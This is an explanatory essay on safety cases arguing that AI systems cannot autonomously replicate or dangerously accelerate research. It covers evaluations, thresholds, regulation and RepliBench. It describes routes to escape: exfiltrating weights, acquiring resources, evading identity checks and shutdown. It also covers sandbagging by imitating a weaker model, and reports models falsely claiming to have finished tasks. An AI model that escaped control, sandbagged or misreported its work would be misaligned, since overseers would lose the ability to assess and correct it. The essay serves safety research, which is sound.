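# Showing that an AI system cannot replicate on its own or speed up research enough to threaten national security

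## What it means to show that an AI system is unable to do something

An inability argument is an argument that an AI system is safe because it could not cause a certain harm even if it tried and no safeguard stopped it. Developers can make this argument about many harms, but two have drawn particular attention. One is autonomous replication, in which a system obtains computing resources, runs working copies of itself there and keeps them running without human help. The other is research acceleration, the factor by which AI speeds up research compared with its pace without AI. The concern is that AI could speed up AI research itself or weapons-relevant science enough to threaten national security.

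Showing that an AI system lacks an ability is harder than showing that it has one. If a system copies itself to a fresh server once in a fair test, that is enough to show that it can. A hundred failures only make the ability less likely, by an amount that depends on how the testers chose the attempts, and a better prompt, another tool or a further week of training might still have brought a success. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests put a lower bound on what a system can do but no upper bound. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) had already pointed out that models sometimes have capabilities that nobody in the research community has noticed.

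### The inability argument among other safety arguments

Other industries cannot wait for proof that nothing will go wrong, so several of them use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport. Firms in those sectors used to show safety by following fixed design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on this approach, because a firm could follow the rules without asking whether its plant was safe. A safety case has an objective, arguments, evidence and a scope, and its reader starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe.

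A safety case's objective can be numerical. In Buhl and colleagues' AI example, the probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below one in ten million per year. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, prefer a threshold in words because, they argue, nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical one for frontier AI. Critics think safety cases create a false sense of assurance, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they are effective.

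*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments that an AI safety case could use into four kinds and illustrates them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because a credible head of the security service says the diamond is safe (deference). For AI, deference would mean that people accept the judgement of an AI adviser that is at least as credible as a human decision-maker.

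Goemans and colleagues define inability and control arguments in similar terms. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system is "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards", and in a control argument, that it is "not capable of X, given existing safeguards". If a developer's monitoring software catches every attempt at replication, that is therefore evidence for a control argument but not for an inability argument.

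Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely first on inability, then on control, trustworthiness and finally deference as systems grow stronger. They rate the inability argument as practical and potentially strong, but say it does not scale to more capable systems. They think a system that could automate half of all cognitive work in a large economy could probably also replicate profitably on the internet, so the argument may stop holding just as systems become most useful. Even then, inability remains part of the safety case. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a note from the British government body that tests frontier models, points out that a developer who relies on safeguards against misuse still has to argue that the system is too weak to cause harm intentionally.

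### Ability, inclination and opportunity

A model that is able to replicate may not do so because it lacks the opportunity or the inclination. A model on a computer with no internet access cannot rent a server to copy itself to, so a tester who watched it for a year would record no copies and learn nothing about its ability. If the model were given internet access and an account with some money in it, it might rent the server within the hour. It might also have the access and the skill but not rent the server, because its training has made it disinclined to do such things.

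European regulation makes the same three-way division under other names. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) separately lists a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. Affordances include access to tools, computing power and the degree of human oversight. The Code lists both self-replication and the automation of AI research as capabilities. The division also fits the first three kinds of argument in Clymer and colleagues: inability arguments concern ability, control arguments mostly concern opportunity, and trustworthiness arguments concern inclination.

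People usually do the research that an AI system might accelerate, so a claim that the system is unable to accelerate research is about what the model and its users can achieve together. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the AI system than without it. A model can provide a great deal of uplift without acting on the world itself.

An inherent inability lies in the system itself, so a developer who claims one may not count missing tools, restricted access or outside defences in its favour. For example, if a model cannot rent a server only because a cloud company checks the identity of new customers, the inability is not inherent, because the obstacle would disappear if the company relaxed the check. Clymer and colleagues say the developer has to imagine that the system is on unmonitored servers with substantial computing resources, or that the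 developer has released it for anyone to download.

The boundary of "the system itself" is less obvious. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, observes that researchers can draw it around the bare model or around the whole deployed product, including its prompts, tools and surrounding software. Drawing it around the product makes it too easy for a developer to claim an inherent inability, because somebody else can put better software around the same model. Drawing it around the bare model raises a problem about training, because enough retraining turns any model into a different one. A claim that no amount of modification could give a model an ability would therefore be empty or false.

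It is sensible for a safety case to state how much future improvement in the model's abilities it covers. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software, plus further training with over 10% of the computing used to pre-train the model. Past either limit, the developer has to write a new safety case. The limit matters most for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. Goemans and colleagues note that a developer cannot effectively take such a model offline once copies exist, so its safety case has to cover a longer period.

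### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation tests what a system can do when it tries. Testers set a task, run the system on it, usually more than once, and score the outcome against a fixed rule or the performance of skilled people. A language model on its own only produces text, so for tasks that involve acting, testers put it into a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and the ability to act in steps. For instance, the harness passes the model's output to a browser or a command line and returns the result to the model, which then generates the next step. Elicitation means getting a system to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, extra computing and further training.

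Barnett and Thiergart describe a case from computer security that shows how much test results depend on elicitation. In a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. A project named Naptime then built a new harness around the same model, and the figure rose to 71% on a first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The 5% therefore reflected the limits of the first harness rather than those of the model.

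An evaluation is one part of an inability argument, and Clymer and colleagues set out the rest. Their standard form relies on proxy tasks, which are test tasks that stand in for a real-world capability that nobody can test directly. For a system that might survive and copy itself on the internet, their example of a proxy task is opening an account on a website for paid piecework. The task is much easier than the harm, and the inference runs through that gap: a system that cannot open the account will hardly support itself for months. The developer has to defend six claims:

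1. A red team, meaning people who take the attacker's part, has identified the strategies by which users or the system itself could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
2. A system that fails the proxy tasks could not carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at those very tasks.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has for them.
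5. The system will go on failing them during its time in use, even as it learns or as people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with the users and the system.

Only the third claim is a test result. Clymer and colleagues are least sure of the fourth, since researchers do not understand well when fine-tuning on human demonstrations brings out an ability. They regard the sixth as hard to justify, because a red team will always miss some strategies.

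Barnett and Thiergart think that this kind of reasoning cannot work at present because no principled method exists for telling whether testers have fully elicited a system's capabilities. A system's failure on a test is therefore not strong evidence of inability. Clymer and colleagues think capability evaluations can still give strong evidence if the developer shows a large safety margin, which is the distance between the best measured performance and the threshold. Their example is GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that could barely write a coherent page of text, so few people would ask for proof that it cannot replicate on its own.

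The two positions are closer than they look. Barnett and Thiergart are right that no set of failures can logically prove a limit on what a system can do, but engineers seldom have that kind of proof for anything. The Naptime case shows the weakness of measuring the margin by test score, since a score of 5% looked far from 100% until a change of harness raised it to 100%. Clymer and colleagues instead measure the margin by difficulty, comparing the hardest version of a task that the system can do with the version that would be dangerous. That margin should survive a better harness more often, though only experiments can show how often. The AI Security Institute similarly finds the inability argument good for systems of low enough capability and advises less confidence in it as test results approach the thresholds.

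Testers may not elicit everything a system can do, and how much this matters depends on whether people or the system itself would use the abilities they miss. Barnett and Thiergart argue that for misuse by people, only the abilities that people can elicit matter, so it is enough for testers to be better at elicitation than any likely attacker. A system that acts on its own, however, might use abilities that no tester found. Claims that a system cannot replicate without human help therefore have to meet a harder standard than claims about people using it to speed up their own research.

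A system may still perform below its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Mahran models this mathematically by representing an agent by the distinctions it can draw. Two inputs that the agent cannot tell apart lie in the same cell of a partition of all possible inputs. The agent must answer both in the same way, because its reply depends on an input only through what it perceives. Let $\Pi_A$ be the partition of the evaluator and $\Pi_B$ that of the system under test.

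If the system's partition $\Pi_B$ refines the evaluator's partition $\Pi_A$, the system draws every distinction that the evaluator draws and perhaps others. If it also knows how the evaluator perceives inputs, it can work out which of the evaluator's cells an input falls into and reply on that basis alone, so its replies are indistinguishable from those of an agent with no extra resolution. If the system instead cannot distinguish two inputs that the evaluator can, it has to give both the same reply, and an evaluator who tries both will notice. Complete testing of this kind therefore gives a lower bound on the system's ability to distinguish inputs but no upper bound. Mahran also concludes that no test of behaviour can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model, so a safety case that argues for inability from behaviour alone has to assume that the model cooperated.

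The result comes from a recent single-author preprint and rests on strong assumptions. It concerns the power to draw distinctions, which Mahran calls necessary but not sufficient for an ability. It also assumes that the system can compute any imitation it needs, which a real model may be unable to do. A developer could therefore argue that its model is too weak to imitate a weaker one consistently across many questions. That would be another inability claim needing its own evidence, probably a little for a weak model and a lot for one near the frontier. As Mahran notes, researchers have already trained models to imitate a weaker model's profile approximately, but training a model to do this is different from a model starting to do it unprompted.

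### Who asks for the demonstration

Demand for such demonstrations grew quickly from 2023. That December, Kinniment and colleagues published early tests of whether language-model agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety and included unaided replication among the red lines that no AI system should cross. Meanwhile, companies were writing safety frameworks, company-wide policies that name dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them and list the precautions required once a model reaches one. By late 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish a framework and four had done so, according to Buhl and colleagues.

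Clymer and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning behind one early rule, in which Anthropic committed to securing a model's parameters more tightly if the model could survive and replicate on the internet. They reason that the model is probably safe if it cannot replicate, or if the company guards the parameters and monitors the model well enough. A model's inability to replicate therefore excuses the company from the stricter precautions. Under a voluntary framework, the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and mostly judges the outcome itself, so it has to convince only itself and whoever reads its reports. Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case must also justify the framework by explaining why a model below the thresholds is safe enough.

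European law puts the burden more firmly on the developer. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, and the provider of a model with such capabilities has special duties concerning systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A further paragraph, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to reject the arguments if the provider cannot demonstrate this, and the model is still treated as presenting systemic risk. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, confirms that the provider bears the burden of rebutting the presumption.

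This is close to a legal demand for an inability argument, but the claim to rebut is about how a model compares with others. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a model could meet that definition while being unable to replicate on its own.

The Code of Practice describes how a provider can comply for models that remain subject to the special duties. Its July 2025 text requires signatories to always assess four risks. One is loss of control, which self-replication could cause, and another is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. For each of the four, the signatory defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and applies them with a safety margin for faulty elicitation and later gains in capability. The signatory then sends the EU's AI Office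 a report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable and states the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

The Code also requires signatories to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could, and to give their testers access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It gives twenty working days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. A model can go without outside evaluation if it scores no higher than an already accepted reference model on lightweight benchmarks and does not differ from it in any way likely to raise the risk. In that case, the provider in effect relies on the safety argument for the earlier model.

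Signatories need not show that a model is unable to do something. They may instead show that safeguards keep the risk acceptable, but their report has to compare the risk under safeguards with the risk from the fully elicited model, so they still have to consider what the model could do without safeguards. Signing is voluntary. Providers can comply by other adequate means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the Commission accepts reports from non-signatories on how they intend to do so. Before it can fine a provider, however, the Commission has to notify the provider of its preliminary findings and let it respond with evidence, according to an implementing regulation on EUR-Lex.

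In the United States, California came close to requiring developers to show that their models lacked hazardous capabilities. Clymer and colleagues quote a bill from early 2024 that would have had developers provide a "positive safety determination" that "excludes hazardous capabilities". The governor vetoed a later version that September. The law that California did adopt in 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They do not have to show that a model lacks any particular ability before they release it, and the state has to prove any violation alleged by its attorney general. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a rule that would move the burden of proof back to developers, who would have to write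 a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system.

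## Choosing the thresholds: how much replication and how much acceleration

Nobody can test whether a system is unable to replicate until someone defines replication. In the weakest sense, most current models can already replicate, because any system that can use a command line can copy a file. Similarly, no developer could correctly claim that a useful model gives no research acceleration at all, since even a search engine speeds up research. Each claim therefore needs a threshold, the level of capability that the developer claims the system does not reach.

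If the threshold is low, testers can often have the model attempt the dangerous task itself, but the claim that the model is below the threshold stops being true sooner as models improve. A higher threshold keeps the claim true for longer, but testers have to infer the model's abilities from proxy tasks, and the claim is less reassuring because serious harm may already be possible below the threshold.

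### From copying a file to a growing population

Replication can mean at least four things, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. The system copies its files to another place.
2. It gets a working copy running on a machine that somebody has given it.
3. It gains a new machine by its own efforts and runs a working copy there.
4. Its copies make further copies, fast enough that the population keeps growing even though some copies are lost.

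*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives definitions that help separate these levels. It defines copying as transferring the model's parameters, prompts and harness, since the parameters alone do nothing. It counts a replication as successful when the new copy answers requests. A stricter criterion, chain replication, requires the copy to start the process again itself on another machine. A copy that only answers requests is unattended software that disappears when somebody switches off the machine.

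An inability claim about an early level is stronger than one about a late level, because a system that cannot run a copy on a machine it has been given will not maintain a thousand copies on machines it has to find. Success at the second level refutes the claim about that level but not claims about later ones. A developer whose threshold is a growing population can therefore report such a success and still maintain its claim, though with a smaller safety margin.

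METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had the fourth level in mind when it published a risk model called rogue replication in November 2024. A risk model describes how a capability could lead to a harm, including the actor, the steps and the target. According to Air and colleagues, METR treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. So the actor is the population of agents, and the two steps are acquiring resources and evading shutdown. Air and colleagues also explain that spreading matters because nobody can contain such an agent at a single point, so defenders have to disable every copy.

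### The arithmetic of growth

The two steps correspond to two numbers. Let $b$ be the number of new working copies that one copy makes per day, and let $d$ be the number of days that a copy survives on average. Over its lifetime, each copy makes

$$R = b \times d$$

further copies. The population grows if $R$ is above 1, holds steady at 1 and dies out below 1. Epidemiologists use the same kind of product to tell whether an infection will spread.

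Suppose each copy makes 0.1 copies a day, or one every ten days. If copies survive for 20 days, $R$ is 2 and each generation is twice as large as the one before. If they survive for only 5 days, $R$ is 0.5. A hundred copies would then produce 50 more, those would produce 25, and the population would disappear after about 200 copies in all. At this rate of copying, the population grows only if copies survive for more than ten days.

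If a system pays for its machines, $b$ depends on its income. If a copy earns 10 dollars a day more than it costs to run, and a new machine costs 100 dollars to set up, the copy can afford one new copy every ten days, so $b$ is again 0.1. A model that is excellent at installing software could still have a low $b$ if it cannot earn money or get machines in some other way.

A system above the threshold can also fail by chance. If copies appear and disappear at random but at constant average rates, and $R$ is 2, the descendants of a single copy die out half of the time, because the first copy often disappears before it has made another. With ten copies at the start, the population dies out about once in a thousand trials. This also helps answer how much human help is compatible with "autonomous" replication. A person who supplies ten machines and then walks away makes early extinction much less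 likely but does not change $R$, so the system's later growth is still autonomous.

Defenders, however, do change $R$. A copy may fail because it did not pay a bill or could not repair its own software, or because somebody found it and shut it down. If $f$ is the daily rate of failures that the copy causes itself and $s$ is the daily rate of shutdowns by defenders, then

$$R = \frac{b}{f + s}.$$

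If a system's copies would last 20 days on average without defenders, $f$ is 0.05, and with $b$ at 0.1, $R$ is 2. If defenders then shut down copies at a rate of 0.15 a day, or about one in seven each day, the copies last 5 days on average and $R$ falls to 0.5, even though the system's abilities have not changed.

This threshold therefore depends on outside defences as well as on the system. A developer who relies on the figure of 0.5 is making a control argument. To argue that the system is inherently unable, the developer may not count outside defences, so $s$ has to be zero, and the system in the example then fails the test. Identity checks at cloud companies can also lower $b$.

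The developer could state which defences it assumes, such as ordinary identity checks but nobody searching for the copies, and claim inability only under those conditions. The claim would then depend on the conditions rather than on an inherent inability, so the developer would have to revisit it when they change. Alternatively, the developer could set the threshold at the third level, gaining a new machine. A system that can never do this has a $b$ of zero, so its population cannot grow however long its copies survive. That claim is easier to state and test, but it will become false sooner.

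### How replication left the company frameworks

Replication was one of the first abilities to trigger precautions in a company's safety framework, but it has since lost that role. Air and colleagues trace this change at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's first framework, from September 2023, listed autonomous replication as a trigger for a stricter tier of safeguards called ASL-3. The second version, from October 2024, made it a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those safeguards, and the third, from February 2026, dropped it from the thresholds for that tier. The second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, moved replication from its tracked categories to a research category, so the ability no longer holds up a release.

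Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model under its ordinary safeguards if the model was far enough from the thresholds. Otherwise it needed the stricter safeguards and a further assessment. Once replication became a checkpoint rather than a threshold, showing that a model could not replicate no longer exempted the company from any requirement.

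Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, 2026, has a threshold for a related concern. It covers systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge, and could therefore plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to apply first to systems used heavily inside AI companies, where they might influence the training of their successors or the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic says that the safety argument may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". Developers could therefore still argue from inability, but about the damage a system could do without copying itself elsewhere.

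Anthropic explains the 2026 rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the overall risk depends on all developers, and that if the careful ones pause alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a reason to make fewer unconditional promises, but it does not explain why replication in particular should stop being a threshold, since a company can keep measuring an ability whatever it promises to do about the result. The critic Nathan Calvin objects to the weaker promises themselves. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, discusses his complaints, which include the loss of Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. In Europe, the Code of Practice still includes replication in its list of capabilities.

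### What a doubling of research means

Research acceleration remains a threshold, which Anthropic sets at systems that can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in certain fields. It gives energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples, but for now it evaluates only AI research. Anthropic says it chose AI research because the work suits the present strengths of AI systems and is easier to assess, and because faster AI research could quickly bring on all the other dangers.

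Either of two conditions is enough to meet Anthropic's threshold. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic sees AI capabilities overall improving at double the baseline rate, or expects them to. For the second condition to hold, it must also be plausible that automating research caused much of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

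Doubling here means making two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. AI progress compounds, so if a year at the baseline rate multiplies some measure of AI development by $g$, a year at $k$ times that rate multiplies it by $g^k$. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the combined gain, or "effective scaleup", is ninefold. At double the rate, the gain is $9^2$, or 81-fold.

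Anthropic also distinguishes doubling progress from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input does not necessarily give twice the progress. A team that writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same experiments to finish. The February 2026 wording allowed both readings, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its published history of the policy. In April the company specified that it meant progress in overall capabilities. Under the productivity reading, a much weaker system could have met the threshold.

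Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a threshold for a narrower quantity, the pace of software progress, which covers improvements in algorithms, data, prompts, harnesses and fine-tuning but not growth in computing power. In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), he calls it dangerous for AI to triple that pace. If the computing power needed to train a model of given ability used to halve every twelve months, it would now halve every four, falling by a factor of $2^3$, or 8, over a year. Davidson compares that to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a year without using any more computing power to train the model. He thinks tripling the pace would probably take AI that can automate more than 75% of the tasks in AI research.

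| Proposal | Level | What has to speed up | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Two years of progress in one | AI progress, with the exact meaning specified in April | 2018 to 2024 |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Double the rate | Overall AI capabilities | Both the expected rate and the fastest extended rate without significant help from AI |
| Davidson, danger level | Triple the rate | Software progress only | 2020 to 2023 |
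| Davidson, warning sign | Three years of progress in 18 months | Software progress only | 2020 to 2023 |

Anthropic's doubling and Davidson's tripling are similar thresholds if algorithms account for half of ordinary progress, as they do in Anthropic's example. In that example, the doubled rate gives an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, or $3^3$. The pace of algorithmic progress would therefore have to triple, which is about Davidson's level. If algorithms accounted for only a quarter of ordinary progress, their pace would have to rise fivefold to double the overall rate.

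The baselines differ more. Nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI, so Davidson uses the pace of a past period instead. This makes the calculation easy, but larger teams or budgets may have changed the pace since then. He therefore requires that AI be a plausible cause, and suggests randomised trials and staff surveys to settle doubtful cases. If a company made three years of progress in 18 months, he would still have it pause until it knew the cause.

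Anthropic requires the new rate to be double both the rate it would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant AI contributions. This guards against calling an ordinary good year an acceleration, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach. The expected rate is a matter of judgement. As AI does more of the research, the periods without its help will be further in the past, and companies will find it harder to say what they would have achieved without it.

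Both methods can miss an acceleration that offsets a slowdown. Suppose research is becoming harder, and its pace would have halved without AI. If AI doubles the pace, the company observes the same rate of progress as before, and neither Davidson's historical comparison nor Anthropic's condition about speed would show the doubling. A safety case that cites steady progress as evidence of inability therefore also has to argue that progress would not have slowed without AI.

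Davidson considers a tripling of the pace of progress dangerous, so he proposes that a company pause at a doubling unless it has strong protective measures in place. This safety margin works only if the pace rises gradually, so he adds a test for sudden jumps. The company might give a model ten AI research tasks and argue that a model unable to do five of them on its own could not speed up research significantly. The test doesn't have to measure the acceleration, as long as it is easy enough that a model that failed it could hardly triple the pace of progress. Davidson calls his paper a rough research note, and his numbers are best read as a proposal for discussion.

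### What "threaten national security" adds

A factor of two or three measures speed, but the claim at issue is that a system cannot speed up research enough to threaten national security. For this, a developer also has to say which research matters and for what reason. The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave a partial list that October. It directed the American AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover capabilities that might threaten national security:

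- helping with offensive cyber operations
- accelerating the development of biological or chemical weapons
- carrying out malicious behaviour autonomously
- automating the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities

The last item connects AI research to national security through the models the research would produce. The list includes no threshold for how much help or acceleration is too much.

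*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper drawing on interviews with senior figures in national security, considers how faster science could affect relations between states. It points to three kinds of harm: new military technology, a shift in the balance of power and the loss of warning time.

For new technology, their main example is detecting submarines. Several countries rely on submarines that carry nuclear missiles, because an enemy who cannot find them cannot destroy them in a first strike. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040, the field would have made a century of ordinary progress. The last of the twelve submarines that the United States now plans would not yet have made its first deployment, and the science would already be fifty years beyond what planners expected when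 that submarine retires.

The example suggests a way to estimate a dangerous level of acceleration. Suppose a threat would arrive in $W$ years at the ordinary pace of research, and a defence against it takes $D$ years to prepare. If AI speeds up the research behind the threat by a factor of $a$, but not the defence, the threat arrives in $W/a$ years. The defence is late if $a$ is greater than $W/D$. If the threat is 30 years away and the defence takes 15, a speedup of more than two times is too much. If the defence takes only three years, the threshold rises to ten times.

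Encryption shows why $D$ can be long. Pruet and colleagues recall that a mathematician published a method in 1994 that a quantum computer could use to break common codes, and that the American standards agency announced a competition for replacements in 2015. Even with trusted replacements available, organisations would have needed many years to adopt them. AI might help design the replacements faster, but it would do less to speed up their adoption by institutions.

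How an acceleration affects the balance of power depends on who has it. If two rivals both double the pace of their military research, neither necessarily gains on the other, but a smaller advantage that only one of them has could be decisive. According to Pruet and colleagues, a country that is behind has little reason to attack if AI's benefits grow gently with the resources a country invests. If capabilities improve abruptly, it has more reason to strike before its rival gains a decisive lead, and even a mistaken belief that an acceleration is imminent could lead to war.

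Warning time also depends on what rivals can see. Military science used to need many people and large investments, which gave other states some view of what was coming. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will make significant discoveries in a data centre where outsiders can observe very little. Similarly, Davidson points out that an AI company can currently largely rule out extremely fast progress by a competitor because it knows roughly how much computing power the competitor has, but that rapid progress in software alone would remove this reassurance.

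None of the three harms follows from a single factor of acceleration. Experts also disagree enormously about how much AI is likely to speed up research. Pruet and colleagues contrast the aim of Microsoft's chief executive, to fit 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, with the view of the researchers Kapoor and Narayanan that AI might slow science down by prolonging the use of wrong theories. Pruet and colleagues find very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. A testable claim has to name a field of research, the actor who would use the results and the time a defence needs, so it depends partly on the defenders, as the replication threshold does.

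### Who chooses the levels

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute object to developers setting such levels for themselves, and compare AI with nuclear power. The engineer Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, based on the risks that people normally accept in daily life. He held that in a democracy technical experts should only measure the risk, and that elected representatives and regulators, informed by public attitudes, should decide how much is acceptable.

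Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have taken over both jobs and use ill-defined terms that nobody can verify. They are mainly concerned with AI in weapons and critical infrastructure, but their objection also applies to the thresholds for replication and research. Starr's limit is a probability of death, whereas Anthropic's research threshold is a level of ability and does not specify how likely a catastrophe would be once a model reached it. The threshold also relies on words such as "plausible" and "substantially", which Anthropic interprets when it assesses its own models.

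The usual reply is that present methods do not support anything more exact. Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it asks for strong arguments instead. Its experience gives this reply some support. Its first policy called for a sixfold safety buffer in scaling. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. In February 2026, it wrote that confidently ruling out its AI research threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

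The reply is only partly convincing. An outsider with access to the company's data could check Davidson's warning sign, an eightfold fall in training requirements within 18 months. The cause of the acceleration and what would have happened without AI are hard to measure. But even if levels have to be vague for now, that does not mean developers should choose and interpret them. If anything, vagueness is a reason to have an outside judge, because a company can interpret a vague level in its own favour more easily than a precise one.

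Anthropic concedes much of this. It notes that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment, and it thinks that third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate, possibly under national regulation. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation along these lines. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the proposal would limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to develop more capable ones, and would let regulators block the training or release of a model whose risks they find unacceptable. Governments have so far borrowed a good deal from the companies' own frameworks, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union.

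## Testing whether a system can replicate on its own

Testers look for replication in two ways. A component test splits replication into steps and measures each one separately, so a developer can argue that the system always fails a necessary step. In an end-to-end test, the system attempts all the steps in a simplified environment, trying to get a working copy of itself running on another machine. Component tests can cover more of the ways a system might replicate, while end-to-end tests show whether it can combine the steps.

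### The argument from a missing step

If replication takes four steps and a system cannot do one of them, it does not matter how good it is at the other three. Let $p_1$ to $p_4$ be the chances that an attempt succeeds at each step, all under the same conditions. Then

$$P(\text{all four steps}) \le \min(p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4).$$

A system that completes three of the steps 95% of the time and the fourth 2% of the time can replicate in at most 2% of attempts, regardless of how the steps affect each other.

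Inferring the ability to replicate from success on individual steps is much harder. Suppose a system succeeds at each of four steps in 60% of attempts. If the steps are independent, it completes all four in $0.6^4$, or 13%, of attempts. If the same attempts succeed at every step, it completes all four in 60% of attempts. If attempts that pass one step tend to fail another, it might never complete all four.

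The main component test comes from the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI. To design it, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench* (2025), adapted fault tree analysis, a method that safety engineers use to work backwards from an accident to the events it requires. They arrived at four domains:

- obtaining the model's parameters from wherever its developer keeps them
- obtaining resources, meaning money or computing power
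- getting a copy running on new machines
- persistence, which means keeping access to those machines and staying out of human control for a long time

The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families across these domains. In one family, the system has to open an account with a cloud company. In another, it has to set up a copy of itself that can do the same task. The testers ran everything in a closed environment and simulated outside services such as payment processors where they could.

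Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, did best, with a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. This standard is lenient, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts has an even chance of at least one success in ten. But it suits an inability argument, because a system trying to replicate can also try again.

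According to UK AISI's *RepliBench* post, which accompanied the paper, the models failed completely at fooling an identity check like those banks use. They also struggled to set up robust, lasting copies from scratch and to get parameters past realistic defences. The institute concludes that, under its risk model, "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate". It does not claim that a model that passed every task could replicate.

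The words "under its risk model" matter because a step that is necessary for one route to replication may not be necessary for another. The models failed at identity checks, which a system may have to pass to rent a server, but a system that breaks into somebody else's server needs neither money nor an identity. A closed model would have to get its parameters out of its developer's computers, whereas an open-weight model can download its own from a public website. Developers who argue that a system can't replicate because it fails at one step therefore have to show that every route includes that step, or that the system fails somewhere on each route. Every route includes getting a model to run on a new machine and keeping it running, so failures at these two steps are better evidence than a failed identity check.

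The missing-step argument also stops holding once models can do the missing step. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations over two years. The best model from early 2023 succeeded in less than 5% of attempts, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded in over 60%. This rise alone does not refute the argument, because the average can rise while one essential task stays at zero. The more informative results by domain show that in 2025 the strongest models did well at obtaining computing power and money but still struggled to get copies running and keep them running, which every route to replication requires.

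The institute judged from this evidence that models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions. It also warned that its tasks are simplified and that a real system would have to complete several actions in a row undetected. Some of the failures may be weak evidence of inability, since models sometimes claimed to have finished a task they had not begun, or refused after noticing that the environment was simulated.

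### Testing the whole chain

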